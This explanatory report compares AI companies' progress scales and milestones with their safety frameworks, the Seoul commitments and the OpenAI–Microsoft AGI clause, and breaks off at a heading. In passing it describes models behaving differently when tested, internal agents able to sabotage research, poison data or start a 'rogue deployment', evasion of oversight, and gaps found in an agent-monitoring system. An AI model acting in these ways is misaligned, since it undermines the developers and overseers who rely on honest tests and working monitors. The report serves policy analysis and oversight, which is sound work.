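# How AI companies' internal measures of progress relate to their safety commitments and to outside oversight

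## What companies measure and what they have promised

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all published scales, indexes or milestones for tracking the progress of their AI systems. Some of these place a system on a path toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work. Others estimate how much of a company's own research AI now does. The companies have also published safety policies that state what they will do if a model becomes capable of causing severe harm. How relevant the measurements are to these commitments varies a good deal, as does whether anyone outside the companies could tell.

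### Progress measures and capability thresholds

An internal progress measure is a scale, index or milestone that a company uses to track how capable its AI has become or how much work the AI does. The research organisation Epoch AI publishes a simple, similar measure from outside the companies, the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to the second edition of the International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a government-commissioned expert review, the index combines scores from 39 benchmarks, or standardised tests, into one scale of general capability. People can use it to compare models and follow a trend, but a higher score does not oblige anyone to act.

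A capability threshold is a level of capability that triggers a stated action once a model reaches it. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a model that can meaningfully help novices create and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Once a model reaches this threshold, a developer that has adopted it must add stronger security, deployment controls and real-time monitoring. A model could score much higher on a general index by getting better at mathematics and still fall short of this threshold, so a rising score alone is weak evidence that a company should have acted.

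Companies' measures of progress and their safety commitments overlap most on AI research itself. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all list AI that can automate or improve AI development among the risks their safety policies cover, but companies also report this capability as progress. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) notes that Google had used AI to generate more than a quarter of its new code. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's figure of a fourfold average productivity gain among staff who used its Mythos Preview model. Such a gain can be good news in a progress update and a warning sign under a safety policy, though staff productivity alone may not show whether a company has reached the threshold its policy defines.

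### Safety frameworks and the Seoul commitments

A safety framework is a company's published policy on which capabilities it tests for and what it will do when they appear. OpenAI calls its version the Preparedness Framework, Anthropic the Responsible Scaling Policy, and Google DeepMind the Frontier Safety Framework. The core of each is a set of if-then commitments. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives the general form: "If an AI model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place." The developer also commits to delaying deployment or development, if needed, until the mitigations are in place.

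The Carnegie paper describes one such commitment. The "if" is a tripwire: the model can advise a malicious actor well enough to give that actor a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The developer may then deploy the model only where a determined user would reliably fail to get that advice from it, and may store the model's weights (the numerical parameters needed to run a copy) only where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain them. A developer that cannot meet both conditions should neither deploy nor store the model, which in practice probably means pausing further development once warning signs appear.

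If-then commitments appeal partly for political reasons. People who expect the dangerous capability next year and people who think it will never arrive can sign the same commitment, because the second group believes it will require little of them beyond some testing. The format also gives testers a definite target and helps a company work out which safeguards it needs to have ready, and roughly when. These benefits depend on specifying the capability and the safeguards precisely enough that a reader could recognise a breach. Google DeepMind's first framework defined its capability levels but left the company to choose the matching safeguards case by case.

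Anthropic had published the first version of its policy in September 2023. In May 2024 the British and South Korean governments used the AI Seoul Summit to spread the practice, and 16 companies signed the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which the UK government describes as a voluntary agreement among leading AI organisations. The forum post *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit* reproduces the text. Signatories agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. They also agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate mitigation, and to monitor how close a model is to breaching them. "In the extreme", they commit not to develop or deploy a model if they cannot keep its risks below the thresholds. They must also explain what part, if any, outsiders play in assessing the risks and the company's adherence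 to its own framework.

These terms give the companies a lot of discretion. Each company sets its own thresholds, with input from "trusted actors". It has to be transparent with the public unless disclosure would increase risk, or would reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit to society. At the same summit, 27 nations agreed to work toward shared thresholds, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. Eighteen months later, a November update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) noted that the field still lacked clear methods for defining acceptable risk or for linking capabilities to it.

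That update counted at least 12 companies with frameworks, more than double the number at the start of 2025: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Other companies had made the Seoul commitments but published no framework. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, names six of them, including Mistral AI, Inflection AI and Zhipu AI, in its *Frontier AI Safety Policies* list.

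The number of companies with safety frameworks also doesn't show how much they differ in what they promise to do when a model reaches a given risk level. Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia all have tiered frameworks, but only Meta has promised to stop development. Its framework, as Bengio and colleagues summarised it in early 2026, rules out releasing a model at its "high" level and stops development at "critical". Microsoft's "high" and "critical" levels call for further review and mitigations. At Nvidia's top risk score, the company completes a detailed assessment and an independent committee, such as its AI ethics committee, has to approve it.

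Companies also rewrite these documents. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy, from 1.0 to 3.4, four of which appeared between February and May 2026. Anyone checking whether a company kept its commitments therefore has to find the version that was in force at the time.

### From evaluation to system card

Under most frameworks, the company evaluates the model, compares the results with its thresholds, adds safeguards, decides whether and how to release the model, and publishes a system card, in roughly that order.

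Evaluation is difficult because testers usually cannot test the capability that worries them. They cannot, for example, ask volunteers to build and release a pathogen with a model's help. The Carnegie Endowment paper describes a range of substitutes. Among the closest to the real task are laboratory studies in which people attempt comparable tasks with a harmless organism. The least realistic are question sets in chemistry and biology, which are cheap to run and which most testers used in 2024. Because answering questions is easier than guiding someone through the real task, a poor score is reassuring, but a good score does not settle whether the model could give that guidance. Even a poor score is reassuring only if the testers tried hard to get a better one, since a model that fails a test may pass it with better prompting, extra training or more tools. Bengio and colleagues add the more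 recent difficulty that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and may behave differently in real use.

For these reasons, companies often build in a buffer and act when results suggest that a threshold is near. In 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all put stronger protections on new models because their own tests could not rule out that the models might help someone make a biological weapon. None had to establish that its model had crossed the threshold. This is decent evidence that thresholds can change what companies do, although the descriptions of the protections come from the companies themselves.

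Safeguards include training the model to refuse, automated monitoring of requests and answers, limits on who gets access, and security around the weights. The company then estimates what risk remains. Some companies write this up as a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a particular setting. They may also hire or invite a red team, a group that attacks the safeguards to find gaps. When a red team has only a few days and restricted access, finding no gaps is much weaker evidence about the safeguards than finding one.

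Test results only partly determine what a company does with a model. It can release the model to everyone, offer it to a small group first, keep it behind a hosted service, or hold it back. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) argues for openness about these decisions in particular, because the effects of a release are uncertain and different levels of risk may warrant different strategies. As of early 2026, Bengio and colleagues found no established way to validate, before release, a developer's judgement that the remaining risk was acceptable. Outside testers sometimes contribute, but the company that set the threshold generally also runs the main tests, judges the safeguards and decides on release.

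The company publishes a system card with the model, which reports the tests and safeguards and some basic facts about training and limitations. Most outsiders learn about everything described above mainly from this card, and they see it only after the company has decided to release the model. The 2025 update notes that evaluation reports often omit details readers need to interpret the results.

### Internal deployment

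The sequence above depends on when a model is released, but a model can do a lot of work before then. Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company, including before or without any public release. Stix and colleagues, most of them at the safety research organisation Apollo Research, reserve the term for systems available only to the developer. Charnock and colleagues deliberately define it more broadly to include any model that does privileged work, such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining core infrastructure, even if customers can use the model too. The broader definition suits progress measures better, because a model that writes a company's training code affects the next model whether or not the public can also buy access to it.

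In April 2025, Stix and colleagues predicted from companies' incentives that AI developers would use their most advanced systems internally first, and might never release some of them. Researchers are an AI company's scarcest and most valuable labour. If a model can do part of their job, it helps build a better model, which can do more of it, and the leading company pulls further ahead. That gives the company a reason to keep its best system to itself. A year later, there was at least one example of a developer using an advanced system internally first. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic disclosed it had used Mythos widely inside the company during the later stages of the model's development.

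The dangers come from the access such a model has. If it pursued goals its developers did not intend, or if an attacker had compromised it, it could skew safety research, plant vulnerabilities in code or poison the data that trains its successors. The LessWrong post *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* points out that testing timed to a public launch would miss all of this. The Seoul text asks for risk assessment across a model's life and, "as appropriate", before and during training, but it has no specific provision for internal use. The person who reproduced the text in a forum post complained about this omission at the time.

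There is now some outside evidence for this concern. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot exercise, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR study the AI agents they used internally. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the main conclusion was that the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which a set of agents runs autonomously without people knowing. METR did not report that this had happened.

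Charnock and colleagues want companies to disclose more about their internal use of AI, including what share of internal computing goes to internally deployed models, how long those models typically run without human steering, and what proportion of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews. Companies have real reasons to hesitate, since such figures could reveal research strategy, and news that one company has shifted computing power toward automated research could push its rivals to do the same. Charnock and colleagues therefore propose giving the public summaries and giving regulators or trusted third parties the details. This seems workable for protecting trade secrets, but it protects companies less from embarrassment, and the researchers concede that a company cannot remove the risk that a regulator will dislike what it reads.

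### Questions for each case, and depths of checking

Four questions help in comparing one company's measure with another's.

- What does the company measure, and who does the measuring? An average of employees' own estimates and a timed trial could both produce the phrase "four times as productive", and they would deserve different amounts of trust.
- Does any result oblige someone to act? A number obliges nobody unless a framework, a contract or a law attaches a consequence to it.
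- What does the company publish? It might publish a headline figure, a full method or nothing until months later.
- Who outside the company can check it, and how thoroughly?

Bengio and colleagues found in 2026 that outside assessments of whether companies comply with their safety frameworks were limited, partly because most of the frameworks were new, public information was scarce and there were no standardised external audits.

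Outside checks can also differ greatly in depth. If a company announces that AI has made its researchers four times as productive, an outsider might examine that claim at any of four levels.

| Depth | What the outsider has | What the outsider can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the claim | The published figure | Whether it fits the company's other statements |
| Reading the method | The definition, the sample and the procedure | Whether the figure measures what its name suggests |
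| Seeing the data | Survey answers, usage logs or test transcripts | Whether the evidence supports the figure, and what the company left out |
| Reproducing the result | The model and the test, or equivalent access | Whether the result holds in someone else's hands |

A system card gives readers a company's claims and sometimes much of the method behind them. In its pilot, METR also had access to the four companies' most capable internal models and to information they had not made public. Outsiders with such access may not be allowed to publish everything they see, so it matters what the company can remove from the published report. METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions except where its report noted otherwise. Hands-on work can also reveal information that no document contains. Charnock and colleagues mention that David Rein of METR spent three weeks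 attacking part of Anthropic's internal system for monitoring its agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

Outsiders can reproduce a score most easily when the benchmark is public and anyone can use the model. If the model exists only inside a company, they need the company's permission. Even a more thorough check does not fix a poor measure. For example, when most models score near the top of a benchmark, outsiders can reproduce the scores perfectly and still learn very little about which model is more capable.

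## OpenAI's five levels, Google DeepMind's levels of AGI and the Microsoft contract

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each defined a scale of progress toward AGI. As far as published accounts show, reaching a level on either scale does not commit the company to any safety measure. Declaring AGI did have binding consequences under OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, but these concerned revenue and intellectual property. The two companies have since removed at least some of them.

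### OpenAI's five levels

OpenAI showed its scale to employees at an all-hands meeting in July 2024. Executives and other senior leaders had put it together, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI develops system to track progress toward human-level AI*, and the company planned to share it with investors and others outside. It was still a work in progress, and OpenAI meant to ask employees, investors and the board for feedback. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* listed the five definitions from an OpenAI document that Bloomberg had reproduced:

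- Level 1, chatbots: AI that can hold a conversation.
- Level 2, reasoners: AI that solves problems at a human level.
- Level 3, agents: systems that can take actions.
- Level 4, innovators: AI that can aid in invention.
- Level 5, organizations: AI that can do the work of an organization.

OpenAI's leaders told staff at a meeting that they believed the company was at level 1 and close to level 2. They also demonstrated a research project involving GPT-4. A person familiar with the discussion told reporters that OpenAI thought the project showed some human-like reasoning. Outsiders had no test, score or transcript to check this claim against.

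The definitions would have made such a test hard to design. Gulf News describes a reasoner as a system that does basic problem-solving tasks as well as someone with a doctorate who has no tools. This doesn't specify which tasks count, which field the doctorate is in or how often the system has to succeed. An agent can spend several days taking actions for a user, but the definition doesn't limit how many mistakes it may make. Reports also word level 4 differently. In the document that Bloomberg reproduced, an innovator can "aid in invention", which a good deal of scientific software already does. In the Gulf News account, it can come up with innovations itself, which is much harder. Axios suspected that AI companies were replacing one vague term with another, since "human-level problem solving" could be as hard to specify as AGI.

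The scale does not mention AGI. Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, asked whether OpenAI would claim AGI at level 5, at level 4 or at some later, undescribed level. She suggested that the omission might be deliberate. By saying it was nearly at level 2, OpenAI avoided looking either behind its rivals or alarmingly far ahead, and it could still announce AGI when it chose. This is a journalist's guess about motives, but OpenAI's contract with Microsoft did give it a commercial reason to care about the timing of that announcement.

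In January 2025, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman wrote that the company knew "how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it". He also predicted that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year. Fortune (2025) reported these remarks in an article about Altman asking enthusiasts to lower their expectations after posts by OpenAI employees started rumours that the company had already achieved AGI. His prediction about agents resembles level 3, but he did not claim in either remark that OpenAI had reached a level on its scale. OpenAI later set separately defined research milestones, such as an automated research intern.

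### Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI

Researchers at Google DeepMind had published a more detailed scale in November 2023. *Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) grades a system on performance, meaning how well it does a task compared with people, and generality, meaning how wide a range of tasks it can do at that standard. The researchers compare systems with adults who have the relevant skill, so they would judge a system's written English against people fluent in English.

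| Performance level | Standard | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
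| 5. Superhuman | Better than all people | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None |

A general system's overall rating is the level it reaches on most cognitive tasks, so a few outstanding skills do not raise the rating. In September 2023, the researchers judged the leading chatbots Competent at short essays and simple programming but only Emerging at most other things, including mathematics and factual accuracy. They therefore rated the chatbots Emerging AGI overall.

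The scale also helps to compare definitions of AGI. Morris and colleagues thought Competent AGI best matched many of them. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, which the researchers matched with Exceptional AGI, two levels higher. Companies using different definitions could therefore disagree about whether a system is AGI even if they agree about what it can do.

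Google DeepMind's scale has a clearer structure than OpenAI's, but it did not come with a test either. The researchers left open which tasks a benchmark should include and what share of them a system must pass. They expected the share to be very high but probably below 100%, since no individual person can do everything. They also wanted testers to be able to add new tasks over time. It would be easier to show that a system had not reached a level than that it had, because a critic would only need to find ordinary tasks that people can do and the system cannot.

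In the paper, the researchers judge a system by what it has shown it can do, whether or not anyone has deployed it, so a model that a company keeps to itself could qualify as AGI. If the definition instead required AI to have replaced a certain amount of human labour, a company could build a sufficiently capable system, hold it back for legal or social reasons and remain short of AGI.

### Autonomy and risk

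Morris and colleagues put autonomy on a separate scale, because a company can choose to give a capable system very little freedom. They also list examples of the risks each level of autonomy introduces.

| Autonomy level | Division of work | Example risks |
|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | A person does everything | The risks that exist already |
| 1. Tool | A person controls the task and automates minor parts | Loss of skills, disruption of established industries |
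| 2. Consultant | AI does substantial work when a person asks | Over-trust, radicalisation, targeted manipulation |
| 3. Collaborator | A person and AI share the work as equals | Emotional attachment to AI, rapid social change |
| 4. Expert | AI leads and a person guides it or does sub-tasks | Mass job losses, widespread ennui, a decline in human exceptionalism |
| 5. Agent | AI acts with full autonomy | Misalignment, concentration of power |

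Greater capability makes higher levels of autonomy possible, but people still decide which level to use. The researchers give the example of a fully self-driving car, which someone might prefer not to use when taking a driving test or when the sensors are unreliable. The levels of autonomy form a second scale that directly covers AI acting without human direction. Axios overlooked this scale in 2024 when it wrote that neither company's five levels referred to such AI.

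The paper also links risk to performance. The researchers expected most risks below the Expert AGI level to come from what people do with AI, whether by accident or on purpose. Expert AGI could displace workers across many industries, although it would make fewer mistakes than less capable systems. The researchers associated the most extreme dangers, such as a system deceiving its operators in pursuit of a badly specified goal, mainly with Exceptional AGI and superintelligence.

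"Levels of AGI" does not say what a developer must do when a system reaches any of its levels. It does make two suggestions that would have brought the scale closer to safety practice. Model cards, Google's equivalent of system cards, should report a model's mixture of performance levels, and any AGI benchmark should include questions matched to Anthropic's AI Safety Levels. These were the tiers in the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, and each came with required protections. Google DeepMind could not link the scale to a safety framework of its own because it did not publish its first one until six months later.

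### One system on two scales

ChatGPT was at level 1 on both scales when the companies first applied them. OpenAI's level 1 required the ability to hold a conversation, while Google DeepMind's was based on how well ChatGPT performed across many kinds of task.

AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its amino acid sequence, shows the disagreement more clearly. Morris and colleagues rate it as a narrow system at the top performance level, Superhuman, because it does this one task better than the world's leading scientists. It has no obvious place on OpenAI's scale. It cannot hold a conversation, so it does not meet level 1's description, yet it can aid in invention, which is the definition of level 4. OpenAI designed its levels to describe a path to AGI and probably never meant them for single-purpose tools. But general systems also acquire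 skills unevenly, and a single sequence of levels cannot describe a model that is good at invention and poor at managing a task over several days.

The scales also use the word "agent" very differently. A personal assistant that could work unsupervised for several days would fit OpenAI's level 3. On Google DeepMind's autonomy scale, "AI as an Agent" is level 5, which the researchers thought would probably require Exceptional AGI or superintelligence. Their definition assumes the system stays aligned without continuous oversight and knows when to consult a person. Many of the agents that companies now use would not meet that standard, even if they can run for a long time. A company could therefore announce that it had built agents in OpenAI's sense without having reached Google DeepMind's level 5.

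### Google DeepMind's cognitive framework

In March 2026 Google DeepMind returned to the question of how to test for AGI. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes a profile of strengths and weaknesses. Several of the *Levels of AGI* researchers, including Meredith Ringel Morris and Shane Legg, also worked on this paper.

The profile covers ten cognitive faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

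Testers would first give the system a broad set of tasks for each faculty, ideally private ones that it cannot have seen in training. They would then give the same tasks to a large sample of people under the same conditions. Finally, they would work out what percentage of those people the system outperforms on each faculty. The results would show, for example, if a system scored above the human median on nine faculties but below it on learning, which an average score might hide.

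The 2023 paper's percentiles were relative to adults with the relevant skill. Burnell and colleagues instead propose comparing systems with a demographically representative sample of adults who have completed at least upper secondary school. Writing better code than the median adult in that sample is much easier than writing better code than the median programmer, so a system could beat the median on all ten faculties without qualifying as Competent AGI under the 2023 definition.

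Google DeepMind had published a testing method but did not yet have the tests it needed. The paper illustrates the method with three hypothetical systems, and the researchers did not think existing benchmarks could reliably evaluate real ones. They found large gaps in tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Many of the good tests were public, so models might have trained on the answers. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced a hackathon on the data science platform Kaggle to build the missing evaluations.

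Burnell and colleagues also prefer to test a whole system, including its tools and the software around the model. This is closer to how people use AI, but a company could then improve its score by building better software around the same model. An outsider would need to know exactly which setup produced the result.

The researchers want an independent third party to audit both the tasks and the results, which would be a stronger outside check than OpenAI's levels have had. But they do not present the profile as a basis for deciding whether to release a model. They recommend testing a system in the setting where people will use it and leave its propensities, such as its willingness to take risks, to other research.

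### Critical Capability Levels

Google DeepMind makes its safety commitments in a separate document, the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). Version 3.1, dated 17 April 2026, was still the latest that July, according to the company's *The Frontier Safety Framework* page. The framework centres on capability thresholds called Critical Capability Levels (CCLs). To set one, the company looks for a plausible way a model could lead to severe harm and identifies the minimum capabilities the model would need.

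| Critical Capability Level | Capability | Recommended security |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear uplift 1 | Helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm at severe scale | Level 2+ |
| Cyber uplift 1 | Helps enough with high-impact cyber attacks to add expected harm at severe scale | Level 2+ |
| Harmful manipulation 1 (exploratory) | Can systematically change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, adding expected harm at severe scale | Level 2+ |
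| Machine learning R&D acceleration 1 | Its use in AI development has made AI progress substantially faster than historical rates | Level 3 |
| Machine learning R&D automation 1 | Can do all the work of any Google team improving AI capabilities, at roughly the same cost | Level 4 |

The security levels broadly follow a scale from the research organisation RAND for protecting model weights, in which higher numbers mean stronger protection. Version 3.1 also introduced Tracked Capability Levels, which cover harm that is significant but not severe. One concerns weapons. The other applies when a model understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google DeepMind cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control.

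The company runs "early warning evaluations" to see how close a model is to these levels. It assesses each new frontier model before its first external release, except for some low-risk releases such as those to a few trusted testers. It also sets an alert threshold slightly below each CCL, so that it has time to act if a model might reach the CCL before the next assessment.

When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google DeepMind assesses how close the model is to the critical capability level (CCL) and draws up a response plan, which usually involves stronger security or safeguards on the model's use. But if the company thinks the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the CCL, it may adjust the alert threshold instead. This is sensible when a test has proved too easy, but it means that knowing only that a model reached the threshold isn't enough to infer that the company added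 any protection.

Reaching a CCL has firmer consequences. Before an external release, Google DeepMind has to prepare a safety case, and an internal governance body has to accept the remaining risk. For the two machine learning R&D levels, the same applies to high-risk internal deployment, which includes using a model to automate AI research. The Seoul commitments had no specific provision of this kind. But the company can continue developing the model without completing these deployment safeguards, and for misuse risks such as cyber attacks, they are required only for external release.

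The company also has considerable freedom to decide what is acceptable. If other public models have similar capabilities and weaker safeguards, it can count that as evidence that its own release adds little risk. It can accept a lower level of security than the table recommends if that level matches what others apply to similar models, or if it judges that the benefits of openly releasing the weights outweigh the risks. The Substack review *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* considered the update an improvement, particularly the Tracked Capability Levels and the stronger security standard, but criticised the framework's continued reliance on internal judgement with limited outside accountability. That criticism seems fair, because Google DeepMind involves outside experts "as needed", whereas its own researchers had proposed an independent audit for their AGI tests, even though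 the results of those tests do not trigger any action.

### Whether the levels and the framework connect

The *Frontier Safety Framework* does not refer to *Levels of AGI* or assign safeguards to that paper's levels. In September 2025, SiliconANGLE (2025) quoted three Google DeepMind employees who described an earlier update to the framework as a way to stay ahead of risks "as capabilities advance toward artificial general intelligence". That connects the two documents only in purpose.

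Both documents cite a 2025 Google DeepMind paper by Shah and colleagues on technical AGI safety. The current version of *Levels of AGI* cites it for the name "Exceptional AGI", which replaced "Virtuoso AGI", and the framework cites it for examples of safeguards. Neither document uses it to match an AGI level with a CCL. Matching them would be difficult because a model could become good enough at cyber attacks to reach a CCL while remaining Emerging at most other tasks, or reach Competent AGI through broad improvements without reaching any CCL.

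Progress measures have a more direct role in the framework's treatment of AI research. For most risks, Google DeepMind has to allow for outsiders who might work harder than its own testers to draw out a dangerous capability, but it does not expect anyone to put significantly more effort into machine learning research than it does. It may therefore use how much AI is speeding up its own research as evidence that a model is near the acceleration or automation level. A productivity figure could then lead to a safety case and stronger security.

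It is less clear how much this constrains the company. The framework gives no figure for "substantially accelerating" and no period for "historical rates", and the company may use the information but doesn't have to. An outsider who learned that Google's researchers had become 50% more productive could not tell from the framework whether this was close to the threshold.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 but did not publish its model card until mid-April, so for about three weeks people could use the company's most capable model without a published account of its safety tests. The present framework would allow a similar delay, because it does not commit the company to publishing a model's test results by the time of release. Google DeepMind aims to share relevant information with government authorities if a model reaches a CCL and poses an unmitigated, material risk to overall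 public safety. That provision does not apply if the company believes that its safeguards have dealt with the risk.

### The AGI clause

OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft attached large consequences to AGI. When Microsoft first invested in 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to cover its costs. According to a later description by OpenAI, quoted by Goldman, its board would determine when the company had attained AGI, and Microsoft's intellectual property licences and other commercial terms would not cover such a system.

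This gave OpenAI's board the power to limit Microsoft's rights by declaring that a technical milestone had been reached. The charter def ​ined AGI as outperforming people at most economically valuable work, which was open to dispute. In December 2024, The Information reported a more concrete definition, based on documents that OpenAI had distributed to investors. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) reproduces a summary of the report. According to the summary, under an undisclosed agreement from 2023, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion.

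Profits are easier to check than general intelligence, but they also depend on prices, costs and competition. If several companies built equally capable systems and undercut one another, perhaps none of them would earn $100 billion. The reported definition referred to the ability to generate the profits, so OpenAI might not have needed to earn them first. In that case, someone would have had to judge a forecast of its profits. *Levels of AGI* had raised a related objection to economic definitions, which is that, for legal or social reasons, a system may never do valuable work that it is capable of doing.

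On 28 October 2025 the companies changed their agreement so that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (OpenAI, 2025). Microsoft would keep its exclusive intellectual property rights, and its Azure cloud service would keep its exclusivity for OpenAI's programming interface, until AGI. The revenue share would last until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end at verification or in 2030, whichever came first. These research rights included models intended only for internal deployment, so a verified declaration could have ended Microsoft's rights to systems the public had never seen. Its rights to other models and products would continue through 2032, even after AGI.

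The panel was a real but limited outside check. It protected Microsoft against a premature declaration, which OpenAI had a financial reason to make. The announcement described no way for the panel to act before OpenAI declared AGI, so the panel offered little protection if OpenAI reached AGI without declaring it. The announcement also left out who would appoint the panel, what evidence its members would see and which definition they would apply. In February 2026 the companies said that the contractual definition and the process were unchanged, but outsiders still could not tell from these announcements whether either included the $100 billion test.

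The companies amended the agreement again on 27 April 2026. Under the terms Microsoft published, OpenAI's revenue share payments continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", at the same percentage and up to a total cap, so declaring AGI would no longer end them. A declaration would previously have ended the exclusivity of Microsoft's licence too, but the licence is now non-exclusive regardless, and OpenAI can offer its products through any cloud provider.

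| Term | October 2025 | After April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's revenue share payments | Until the panel verified AGI | Through 2030, with a cap, whatever the technology's progress |
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032, including models after AGI, with exclusivity until AGI | Through 2032, non-exclusive |
| Cloud access to OpenAI's programming interface | Exclusive to Azure until AGI | Any cloud provider |
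| Microsoft's rights to research methods | Until the panel verified AGI or 2030 | Absent from the announcement |
| Expert panel | Verifies a declaration of AGI | Absent from the announcement |

Willison took the phrase about technology progress to mean that the AGI clause no longer applied, and noted that The Verge had reached the same conclusion. That is right for the revenue share and exclusivity, but less certain for the research rights, because the April announcement does not mention them and was published without the full contract. If the October terms on research still apply, a panel could still end Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential methods and internal models before 2030.

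## OpenAI's automated research intern and its Preparedness Framework

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can do some of the work of its own research staff. AI that speeds up AI research is also one of the risks covered by the company's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. The milestone and the framework's thresholds cover the same kind of work, but OpenAI defined them so differently that reaching the milestone does not show whether the company has reached a threshold. In November, OpenAI published several years of data on how well its models predict text, which gives outsiders another way to judge how fast it is progressing.

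### The evidence for the research intern

Sam Altman set the target in October 2025, when he predicted an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a more capable AI researcher by March 2028, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*. OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had met the first deadline. It defined a research intern as a system that handles "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. The 2028 system would work under human supervision to advance deep learning and alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as their developers intend.

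Much of the evidence concerns how heavily staff use coding agents. By mid-August, the median researcher, ranked by agent use, was using more than $600 of AI computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the researcher at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000. Across the research organisation, agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, they had run for less total time than staff worked. These figures measure spending and running time, so an agent that ran for eight hours and produced nothing useful would still add a full workday. eWeek pointed out that the 3.1 figure shows how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

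OpenAI also reported that researchers were writing code faster and running more experiments. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026, but the company's computing power had also grown significantly, so agents may account for only part of the increase. OpenAI warned that the tasks hardest to automate will increasingly limit the pace of research. For example, if coding takes half of a project's time, even instant coding would only double the project's speed.

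OpenAI sorted the agents' output using Epoch AI's list of the phases of AI research, which runs from deciding what to work on to communicating the results. Every category grew between January and August. Code for research and infrastructure was the largest category in January, and technical help and the monitoring of training runs later grew notably as well. High-level planning remained a tiny share. Researchers also posted fewer requests for technical help in one of the main internal support channels, and one team stopped holding its help sessions. Both changes suggest that staff found the agents useful enough to ask colleagues less often, though they are little evidence of the overall speed of research.

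The success rates are closest to what the definition describes. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at researchers' tasks, and grouped the tasks by how long a person would probably need. From January to July, success rates generally rose across several groups. But over the last six months, people still intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks in the 4-to-8-hour group.

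That is consistent with the announcement, because the definition allows for human direction. But it makes the claim hard to assess, since an intervention could be anything from a quick correction to the rescue of a failing project. Eight hours is also only one workday, while the definition includes tasks that take a few days. OpenAI's written summary includes no comparable figure for those longer tasks, which are the hardest part of the definition to meet.

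Ramez Naam (2026), in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?*, disagreed about the trend and read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. The trend is hard to interpret, partly because OpenAI left out tasks with uncertain outcomes and data points with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. If researchers gave agents more open-ended work as the year went on, many of those tasks might have had no clear outcome and been left out. Outsiders would need the task records to check whether this happened.

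OpenAI did not attach any safety measure to reaching the milestone. The announcement described a pause in some training and new restrictions on GPT-6 Astra, but the pause followed a security incident and the restrictions followed evidence of possible Critical cyber capabilities. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a separate post at the same time, calling on AI companies to slow down voluntarily and asking for mandatory safety rules. OpenAI itself wanted the law to require companies to publicly track their progress toward recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same.

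### How the Preparedness Framework works

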